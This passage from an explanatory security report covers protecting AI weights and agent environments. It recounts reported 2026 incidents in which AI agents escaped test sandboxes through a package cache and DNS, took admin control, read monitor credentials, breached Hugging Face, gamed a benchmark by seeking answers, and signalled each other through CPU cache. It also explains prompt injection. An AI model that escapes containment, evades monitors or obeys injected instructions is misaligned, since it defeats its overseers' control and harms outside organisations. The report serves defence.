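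How the intruders got the key is still unknown. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) gave an explanation that involved a failure of segregation. According to the report, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find faults. A software error left the key in the dump, which then moved from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. The intruders had compromised an engineer's account with access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this "the most probable mechanism".

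Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024. The correction kept a broader "leading hypothesis" that operational errors had let key material leave the secure environment. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the intruders obtained the key, and that it had no evidence of anyone moving the key improperly.

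It is therefore unconfirmed that a secret escaped through a debugging file in this case, but it was possible, since Microsoft acknowledged that its debugging process had not prohibited moving crash dumps out of the signing environment. Whether or not that happened, Norwick should treat crash dumps from the weight store as no less sensitive than the store itself.

The evidence about the engineer's account is better. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of Affirmed's engineers corporate credentials. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. In 2021 the intruders captured a token and reused it to sign in as the engineer. Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected to the 2023 theft, but has no direct evidence.

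The Board did not know how the key got out, but it identified what would have limited the damage. The key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys automatically, and it would not have opened any organisation's email without the error in checking tokens. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using logs available only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

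### One code change, from laptop to weight store

The weight store also needs a rule for which programs may run, and Norwick admits only signed code. Like most software companies, it separates development, where staff write and try things out, from test, where they check a finished candidate, and production, where the approved version does its real work. For training code, production is the weight store. A small change to that code goes through these steps:

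1. The researcher signs in to the research cluster from her laptop, writes the change there and tries it on a small model. Her account can propose changes but cannot approve them.
2. A colleague reads the change and signs an approval with a personal key. The system rejects approvals from the author.
3. A build machine combines the approved code with fixed versions of the libraries it needs and produces the program that will run. Staff cannot log in to this machine, because anything they altered there would escape the review.
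4. Separate test machines run the program on a small model and harmless data. They have no valuable weights, and they record any attempt to open unexpected files or connections.
5. A signing service computes the program's hash and checks that the approval and test results belong to that exact program. It then signs the program with a key that never leaves a hardware security module.
6. The weight store recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If anyone has altered a single byte since signing, the program does not run.
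7. The program starts with a token that is valid only for this job.

An intruder with the researcher's password can complete only the first step. To get further, they would have to deceive her colleague or take over the build machine or the signing service, so those systems need almost as much protection as the weight store. A signed program can still be unsafe, because the reviewer and the tests can both miss the same flaw.

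Norwick also has to decide what counts as code. A settings file that determines where checkpoints go can do as much harm as a program, so it needs a signature too. A signed program that runs any script it receives would make the rule pointless, so the SL5 draft bans interactive programming in weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chips themselves to check signatures, even on the small compiled routines that carry out individual operations.

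Similar signatures can protect models and the records that describe them. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced guidance on signing machine-learning files, intended as a step towards tamper-proof records.

### Why AI research strains these stages

At an online shop, developers can usually write and test code without customers' real orders, so the shop can keep them out of production with little disruption to their work. But AI researchers often need to work on the production asset itself, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and interpretability research reads them. Some faults also appear only when a model trains at full size, so Norwick's test machines would never reproduce them.

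Researchers therefore want direct access to the weights, and they tend to copy them to wherever it is most convenient to work. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected this to become less common. At Norwick, a copy on a laptop would put the model on the office network, outside the boundaries meant to protect it.

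Speed is the other difficulty. If review, building and testing take two hours, a researcher who waits for each result can make at most four changes in an eight-hour day. She may want to make one every hour, because each result suggests the next experiment. If a rule halves researchers' output, they will constantly ask for exceptions, and some of their requests will be reasonable.

Norwick could sign a general experiment program once and let researchers change certain numbers within set limits, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. For interpretability research, it could equip the store with signed measurement tools that return only summaries. Both methods are fast for experiments that somebody anticipated, but a new idea still has to wait for review.

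Experiments outside the SL5 draft's weight enclaves avoid this wait, but work on a covered model's weights does not. Automated research adds to the strain because AI models can write code much faster than people can read it. A second model could review the code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside data may contain inputs designed to compromise code review by language models. Model reviewers could still catch many mistakes, but it would be risky to make them the only check on code that runs next to the weights.

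### The SL5 draft's five staff levels

Thiergart and colleagues would assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. The levels range from SenL-1, for basic corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians, the people directly responsible for the weights. Each level adds obligations to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Obligations in the access agreement | Checks and physical access |
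|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality; accepting monitoring | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Accepting two-person approval; giving notice of travel | Interviews with the employee and referees; needs an escort in red zones |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | The same interviews; intensive monitoring; may enter red zones without an escort |

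All employees would fill in a long background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The developer would repeat its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and whenever monitoring raised a concern or someone moved to a more sensitive role. It would also review each position's level every year, since the access that comes with a job can grow without a change in title.

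Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for a private company, but doubt that it is enough. A company can check only sources that private employers may lawfully use, and a foreign intelligence service can prepare an applicant to pass those checks. The draft also leaves open whether developers can do the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, and how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, which is an important question in a field that recruits internationally.

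Government help could come through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, an undated, unofficial copy of reworded text for the standard, sets out two options. A formal government partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need new law. Alternatively, developers could adopt the five levels on their own. Nevo also includes personnel security in the proposed national programme.

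### Two people for operations on weights

The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on covered models or their encryption keys, partly because private vetting has limits. For operations on weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. At Norwick, these operations would include releasing a model to public serving, deleting checkpoints and changing the weight store's allow list.

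Suppose Norwick has 20 custodians, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is under 2 per cent. The real benefit of requiring two custodians to approve an action is probably smaller, because a state that has placed one agent may well have placed another, and one agent may be able to talk an honest colleague into approving something harmful.

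Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to enforce the rule. One is an approval workflow, in which software blocks an action until two people have signed in and approved it. This is flexible, but whoever controls the software can bypass it.

The other is split knowledge, in which nobody holds a complete key. To split a key K, Norwick can generate a random number R of the same length and give one custodian R and the other K ⊕ R. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Combining the shares in the same way recovers K, because R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K. Someone with only one share learns nothing about K, since every possible key is still equally likely. But the machine that combines the shares holds the complete key, so it has to be inside the weight store. If either custodian loses a share, the key can't be recovered. A more elaborate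 scheme can avoid this by creating, for example, five shares, any two of which are enough.

Two-person approval works only if both people check the request. If the same two colleagues approve each other's requests every day, they may stop reading them. The US catalogue of controls behind the draft suggests rotating the duty, mainly to make collusion harder, but rotation may also keep approvers attentive. Norwick also needs enough custodians on call to handle a fault at night. If it relies instead on an emergency override that one person can use, an intruder needs only that person's credentials.

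## Services that have to cross the boundary

Norwick's custodians approve a handful of operations on the weights each day, but programs in the research cluster and the weight store send thousands of small requests that nobody reviews. A program might need to download a library, look up another machine's address, check a login or write a log entry. Each request goes to a service, and many of those services have their own connections to the outside.

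### What an isolated environment still needs

| What the zone needs | Direction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | In | Hostile code arrives inside a library, or the package service becomes a way out |
| Training and test data | In | A model learns from poisoned text |
| Updates for operating systems, drivers and firmware | In | Known flaws stay open, or a tampered update runs with high privileges |
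| Name lookup | Questions out, answers in | Programs cannot find each other, or the questions carry information out |
| Login checks | Both | Nobody can sign in, or an intruder can sign in as anyone |
| Logs and performance figures | Out | Staff cannot see faults, or stolen data leaves inside log entries |
| Results | Out | Stolen data leaves along with the answers |

Name lookup is easy to overlook. Programs refer to other machines by name, and a Domain Name System (DNS) server turns each name into a numerical address. If the server has no record of a name, it normally forwards the query to servers on the internet, so the query leaves the zone even if the firewall blocks all other traffic. The US catalogue of controls that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the SL5 draft explicitly applies its information-flow rules to name lookup. Norwick could run a DNS server that holds records only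 for its own machines and rejects all other queries.

Behind an air gap, Norwick would still need everything in the table, so it would have to run lookup and monitoring servers there along with the login servers.

### Mirrors and caches

AI software uses hundreds of open-source packages from public registries. An isolated zone can get them from a mirror or a cache. The difference between the two matters for security, although people often use the words interchangeably.

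A mirror holds copies of libraries that somebody outside the zone has chosen and delivered. If a program requests a library that the mirror does not have, the request fails. A cache fetches the missing library from the internet, passes it on and keeps a copy for the next request. Researchers tend to prefer a cache because it makes every public library available immediately. But it needs a working internet connection, and programs inside the zone control when it uses that connection and, within limits, what it fetches.

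Norwick would add a library to a mirror in four steps:

1. The researcher asks for a particular version of the library.
2. A machine outside the research cluster downloads it, with the packages it depends on, into a staging area that programs in the research cluster cannot contact.
3. Software in the staging area checks each file's hash, scans it for known malware and runs the library in a sandbox to see whether it tries to open unexpected connections.
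4. A transfer program copies the approved files to the mirror, which accepts files from no other source. Research machines can read from the mirror but cannot write to it.

This might take half a day. Waiting gives other users time to discover that a new release is malicious, but it also delays security fixes. If Norwick updates its mirror every Monday and a publisher fixes a dangerous flaw on a Tuesday, the research cluster runs the flawed version for another six days.

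### Screening what comes in

Thiergart and colleagues want the staging area for outside data to be physically separate from internal systems. The transfer mechanism should block anything unscreened, so that a hurried employee cannot skip the check. Their rule covers everything a model might read, including test questions, prompts, code, settings files, images and sound. It would apply stricter thresholds to riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the infrastructure.

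Screening is the weak part of this design because nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned documents. Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and do not know whether the necessary research breakthroughs will come.

Even a fairly good detector would create a lot of work. Suppose Norwick receives ten million documents, 100 of them poisoned, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 poisoned documents and about 100,000 harmless ones, and miss ten poisoned ones. One reviewer checking 400 documents a day would need about 250 working days to check everything flagged. The SL5 draft allows a developer to review a sample of what its detectors quarantine rather than all of it. Norwick could discard all the general training text that was flagged and lose about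 1 per cent of the delivery, but it could not do the same with security updates.

Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can rescan old data when detectors improve. A rescan might reveal the ten missed documents a year later. By then a model might have trained on them, and Norwick would have to decide whether to retrain it.

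### Transitive paths

A transitive path is an indirect route out of a zone through a system that the zone is allowed to contact. Norwick's research cluster is not allowed to contact the internet, but if it uses a package cache, it can contact the cache, which can contact the internet. A program on the cluster that can make the cache send arbitrary messages is effectively on the internet, even though every firewall is working correctly.

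A path to the internet can pass through several services. The weight store sends progress figures to a collector in the research cluster, the collector installs packages from the cache, and the cache fetches them from the internet. Three teams may have approved these connections separately, each for a good reason. To find such paths, Norwick can draw every zone and service as a point and every permitted connection as an arrow, then look for any chain of arrows from the weight store to the internet. A chain shows which services Norwick is trusting, but it does not prove that an intruder can get through, because each service along it would also need a flaw or feature that passes something on. A mirror that staff fill from outside needs no outgoing connection, so a chain that reaches it ends there.

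Some simple arithmetic shows how much one such service can matter. Suppose two layers, such as a sandbox's own network filter and a separate firewall, each fail to stop one escape attempt in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Now suppose both layers permit connections to a package service that also fails once in 100. The chance of escaping by either route is

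1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0101

or about one in 100. A third layer on the direct route would barely change this total, because nearly all the risk comes from the service. Norwick would do better to put an independent filter on the service's own outgoing connections. If that filter also misses one attempt in 100, the total falls to about one in 5,000.

AI tests often run the same task many times, which magnifies differences in the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If that chance is one in 100, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds. If it is one in 10,000, the chance over 300 attempts is about 3 per cent. Real failures are less random than this, because a flaw that works once usually keeps working until somebody fixes it.

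### How agents left OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a package service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report the following month. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but much of the account rests on OpenAI's own investigation.

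OpenAI's research environment gave each agent a container with the tools of an ordinary computer, and controlled its network access separately. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or the ability to install packages. The containers used internal services so that they would not contact public registries directly. One of these services was a copy of JFrog's package software, Artifactory, which OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI calls these services mirrors, but Artifactory worked as a cache because it could fetch outside files on request. OpenAI intended it to reduce direct contact with the internet and make installations more reliable.

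The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the tasks as intended. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group.

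Earlier training runs had also given agents reasons to try to cross the boundary. In May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed online documents it had no permission to access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but the agent kept looking for a way out, and the package service was one of the few things it could contact. Organisations can make such attempts less likely by checking that everything a task needs is already inside the zone.

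### From the first signs to containment

Agents first reached the internet through a flaw in the package service on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and saw an agent using the service to communicate with others. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service.

The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop.

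The service failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage discovered that someone had administrator control of the service, and they took it offline. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaw they knew about, restricted the requests agents could make and withdrew a login that many workloads had shared. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after it came online.

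This time they had used a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had repaired one weakness but left the transitive path open, since agents could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet.

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked it. But those controls covered only the direct route, and the agent got out through the package service instead.

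Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, partly by using logins that its users had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual account activity connected with the package service. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and made the incident public on 21 July.

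The agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to contain them. Their attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, triggered that alert. Without those attacks, Hugging Face might have been the one to tell OpenAI's staff about the escape.

### The consequences

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another outside service and a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. Modal's technology chief said in a statement that the agents did not compromise Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026, *10 posts tagged “openai-hugging-face-incident”*).

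Agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool meant to monitor them. They also replaced a trusted file in the package service's cache with one of their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran it. In a separate test, a different model found material that earlier agents had left in this shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

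OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. It shut down workloads using the research model that drove most of the activity and moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

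### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI began by blocking all outbound connections from workloads in the affected research environment. It required every workload there to run in a micro virtual machine, blocked access to the package service and later removed that service. It also deleted private links between the environment and the service that fetched web pages.

The longer-term design assumes that an attacker may compromise an individual workload, service or machine. When OpenAI reported these changes in August, some were complete and others were still under way.

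Two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, limit which internal and external destinations a workload can reach. If a fault in the sandbox lets a forbidden connection out, the cluster's controls should still block it. If each layer failed one time in 100, independently of the other, both would fail together about one time in 10,000.

OpenAI does not allow high-risk workloads to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. If a task needs web pages, these workloads may use only a service that supplies stored copies. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may have pages fetched live. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still reach.

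High-risk code must run in a virtual-machine sandbox. OpenAI does not rely on this sandbox alone, because agents have already broken out of one layer of sandboxing.

Technical controls prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits or creating new ways out, because a program that can edit its own firewall rules is not really confined by them. During the incident, agents used stolen access to create new public entry points to OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems.

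**Fast shutdown.** OpenAI is building tools that can stop all tests of a given type, or all runs of a given agent, across the company. Staff are on call at any hour for the most serious alerts, and must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers an alert.

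OpenAI thinks its current monitoring, which also examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Staff did receive an alert in June, two weeks before the breach.

### Whether the connection was necessary

Jason Keirstead, technology chief of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". He would have had the agents send their requests to people, or to other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. That location is essentially the mirror that Norwick fills from a staging area. Keirstead also said that high-security tests normally put a hardware data diode around the sandbox.

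In its defence, OpenAI says that some workloads needed packages or browsing, and that its controls balanced usefulness against the threat as it understood it then. This argument is reasonable for open-ended research, where nobody can predict every library an agent will need. It is weaker for a test with 898 fixed tasks, because the testers could probably have identified most of the necessary packages beforehand. Missing packages would have spoiled an occasional result, but that seems acceptable when the models have fewer safeguards and the test rewards breaking into software.

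If an outside agent handles the requests in Keirstead's alternative, it could itself become the transitive path, because it reads text written by the confined agent and has internet access. Having a person handle them would be safer but slower. Delivering a fixed set of packages before the test begins would avoid both the risk and the delay.

The agents got past the network controls through the package service, although the sandbox had seemed strong. On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on using micro virtual machines to contain agents that might try to take over their host. After the breach, The Stack concluded that OpenAI had reinforced the sandbox but neglected a connection leading out of it. OpenAI's later report complicates that conclusion, because the agents had also taken control of a virtual machine around the sandbox.

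Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped with suitable hacking tools, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". He wrote this a month before OpenAI described the several previously unknown flaws involved, which an older model might have struggled to find. The criticism of the design holds either way, because a developer testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model should expect it to find flaws that nobody has reported.

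OpenAI's tools raised alerts in June and early July, and its staff investigated them, so Keirstead's complaint that nobody seemed to be monitoring the environment is less well supported. Both times, staff found the agents' activity but did not recognise how serious it was.

### Boundaries that were never in place

The July incident was a breach because agents exploited flaws to get around OpenAI's working boundary. In other cases, the boundary is missing from the start because someone forgot a firewall rule or connected a test to the live internet instead of a simulated network. A model can then reach real systems without breaking out of anything, and may have no clear sign that they are real.

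A missing control has the same effect on the combined risk as one that fails every time. Norwick may believe that two layers give it a risk of one in 10,000, but if one was never switched on, the real figure is one in 100. If both are missing, the first attempt succeeds. Better sandbox software would not help. Norwick would need to try forbidden connections from inside the sandbox before each test and refuse to start the test if any succeeded.

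Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. In October, ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) listed Google among the companies affected by similar cases. Neither the Axios nor the ETV Bharat article explains how the tests at Meta or Google were set up, so it would be premature to treat these cases as evidence that models can defeat a working boundary.

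One failure can also combine both problems. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot, even though its web access consisted of an offline copy. The web proxy blocked the model's direct request, but the model got through using the name-lookup server, which could still contact the public internet and had no adequate block.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not access the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it was expected to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then added blocks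 at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and limited name lookups to a short list. It had announced two network layers in August, but a layer protects only against the kinds of traffic it covers.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident and resumed it on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it would train these models without access to the live internet until it had adequate safeguards. They now learn to browse and use applications in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", built from stored web pages. ETV Bharat also reports that OpenAI believes training and most testing do not need the internet. OpenAI has largely conceded the critics' point about live connections, though building and maintaining a useful copy of the web takes far more work than running a cache.

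OpenAI kept some connections after July because it needed them for performance figures, logging and login checks. In the autumn, it had teams of its own AI agents attack the research environment. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Such services usually get less attention than a sandbox. OpenAI has since installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

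OpenAI also says its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This can be true despite the long list of vulnerabilities, because when an agent exploits a flaw in one service, another layer may still block the way out or an alarm may go off. The claim is weaker than saying that no route exists, and it depends on the monitors. The September run continued for hours after one of them had raised the alarm.

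Agents without internet access could still communicate with each other. In one exercise, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged test secrets through shared processor hardware, without any network connection. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that OpenAI added checks for this kind of communication to its monitoring.

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic had begun limiting live internet access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. According to UA.News, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said on the day of the announcement that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

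## AI systems connected to tools and other software

An AI agent that is allowed to act in two zones connects them in normal operation, because it reads text in one and acts in the other based on what it read. A package service, by contrast, connects two zones only if something in it forwards traffic between them.

Suppose Norwick gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their incoming email, searches internal documents and sends replies. An outsider emails an employee and includes an instruction for the assistant to find the plan for the next model release and send it to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it opens the plan under the employee's login and emails it out. The firewall permits the incoming email, the document access and the outgoing email because staff make the same connections all day. The outsider gets the plan without contacting the document store, which they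 could not have reached directly.

This can also happen closer to the weights. A research agent that reads web pages and edits training code connects the internet to the research cluster, which supplies code to the weight store. An allow list controls which machines the agent may contact, but does not stop it from following instructions in a web page instead of Norwick's.

### Why the assistant obeys a stranger

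Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly follows instructions contained in the material it reads. A language model receives the employee's request, the email and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named the problem after SQL injection, in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which attackers directly trick a model into doing something embarrassing.

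Some companies sell filters that they claim catch 95 per cent of injections, a rate Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep sending differently worded emails until one gets through. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks bypassed one combination of defences every time and 12 others with similar ease.

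According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Norwick's assistant has all three. Removing any one would prevent the theft but make the assistant less useful.

Without private data, the assistant could translate messages and draft polite replies, but it could not tell a supplier which delivery date Norwick had agreed to. The mailbox is private too, so it could see only the message an employee gave it.

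Without untrusted content, the assistant could still answer questions about company policy or compare old reports, but it could no longer handle outside email, which is probably the job staff wanted it for. Norwick would also have to keep outsiders' text out of its internal documents, which is difficult when staff save suppliers' attachments and customers' complaints among them.

If the assistant had no way to send data out, it could still read everything and write a draft for the employee to check and send. This keeps most of its usefulness, so it is probably the best choice for Norwick, though nobody would get a reply overnight and a hurried employee might send a draft unread. Norwick would also have to block images that load from outside servers and links that the employee could click, because either can carry stolen text in its address.

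These three conditions concern theft, but an assistant that cannot send anything might still follow instructions in an email to delete files or give its user a false summary.

### Flaws in commercial assistants

Within a few weeks in 2025, researchers reported flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official connector for AI agents. The GitHub connector combined all three conditions in one tool. It could read problem reports that anyone may file on a public software project, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes. A stranger's report could therefore lead an agent to publish private code using only access that the user had granted.

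Willison writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he lists, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This is a sensible emergency measure, but the model remains just as easy to trick, and a new feature that contacts an outside server may let data out again.

Researchers later demonstrated a similar theft with Google's coding tool Antigravity, according to Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025). The model followed instructions hidden in a web page that appeared to offer technical guidance. It collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them to a malicious site through the tool's browser.

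### How connectors multiply the bridges

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI systems to find and use tools from many suppliers. Linking five assistants to 20 tools individually would take 100 pieces of software. With a common standard, each assistant and each tool needs only one, or 25 in total. An employee can then add a tool in minutes, without asking a developer to build the link.

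An attacker can also combine each new tool with the others. Suppose Norwick's assistant has connectors to four sources of private data, five sources of outside text and three ways to send data out, which makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 possible combinations. If an employee adds a connector that fetches web pages, it brings in outside text and can also send data out in the addresses it requests, so the total rises to 4 × 6 × 4 = 96. Norwick may have reviewed each connector and found it reasonable on its own, but the danger comes from the combination. Vendors cannot fix this either, because the user chose which tools to combine.

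Robert Barton, an engineer at Cisco, told IT Brew that MCP and similar protocols are "not really built with security in mind at all". He also thinks companies have to adopt them, and compares rejecting them to refusing to use the internet in the 1990s. He says strict segmentation conflicts with the flexibility AI tools need, sometimes because the model runs in the cloud. Norwick could allow connectors but approve them as sets, and require a person to approve any set that meets all three conditions.

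### One agent per zone

The simplest architectural solution is to split the assistant into two agents. A mail agent reads outside email but has no access to internal documents, and a document agent searches internal files but cannot contact anyone outside. If each runs on its own machine with its own account, firewalls and access rules can enforce the split, so Norwick doesn't have to trust either model to respect it.

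This works well for tasks that stay in one zone. But replying to a supplier with the agreed delivery date requires both agents. If the mail agent passes the supplier's text to the document agent, any injected instruction goes with it. If the document agent then returns whatever it was asked for, the two zones are connected again.

### Rules from the 1970s

Computer scientists studied a similar problem long before language models existed. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for military computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy. Under their rules, a program may not read data above its clearance, and once it has read secret data, it may not write where people with a lower clearance could see the result. Kenneth Biba then wrote matching rules to prevent tampering, which bar less trustworthy data from influencing anything more trustworthy. *SPA* (2026) applies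 both sets of rules in its proposal for securing AI agents across successive requests.

An agent that followed both would have these permissions:

| What the agent has read | May it write to outsiders? | May it change trusted systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted data | Yes | Yes |
| Secret, trusted data | No | Yes, if those systems may hold secrets |
| Public, untrusted data | Yes | No |
| Secret, untrusted data | No | No |

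Once Norwick's assistant has read one internal document and one outside email, it reaches the bottom row and can do almost nothing useful. The rules also block it from sending a confidential file to an outside lawyer, even when an employee deliberately tells it to. Modern designs try to allow more work while keeping most of the protection.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a rule that lets an agent send secret data if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Under this rule, the agent could send the file to the lawyer but not to the stranger. The paper also replaces the two levels of secrecy with a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. To track trustworthiness, the system instead combines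 the lists of people who could have written to each document, because any of them might have influenced the summary.

### A planner that never sees the email

A single agent that reads everything quickly loses its permissions, so another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, with two large language models (LLMs). Google DeepMind developed it in 2025 into a system called CaMeL, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. If a Norwick employee asked for a summary of the day's supplier emails to go to her manager, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

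1. The planner, a model with access to tools, reads the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them with tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. A second model, the reader, summarises the emails. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can spoil the summary but cannot make the reader send anything.
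4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against Norwick's policy. The manager's address came from the employee, and the manager may read the emails, so it sends the summary.

The tags are needed because an attack can succeed even when the models are separated. For example, the employee might ask the assistant to find a colleague's email address in a chat channel and send him the meeting time. The planner's program is harmless, but an injected message could make the reader return an attacker's address. The tag shows that the address came from an untrusted message, so a policy can block the email or require the employee's confirmation.

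CaMeL normally checks each action just before carrying it out, so it may find a forbidden step only after an hour's work. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts. Their software turns the program into a map of every order in which the steps could happen, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule, such as a rule against disconnecting a machine without the incident team's approval. If the tool finds a forbidden path, the planner receives a description of it and tries to repair the program. Because the map simplifies loops, the software can also reject some safe programs.

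### When the plan depends on what the email says

A planner that never reads the data has trouble with tasks whose next step depends on it, such as creating a calendar entry if an email requests a meeting. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the planner get limited information about the data. It stores untrusted text in named variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading. The planner can then query the reader about whether the email contains a meeting request and accept only yes or no as the answer.

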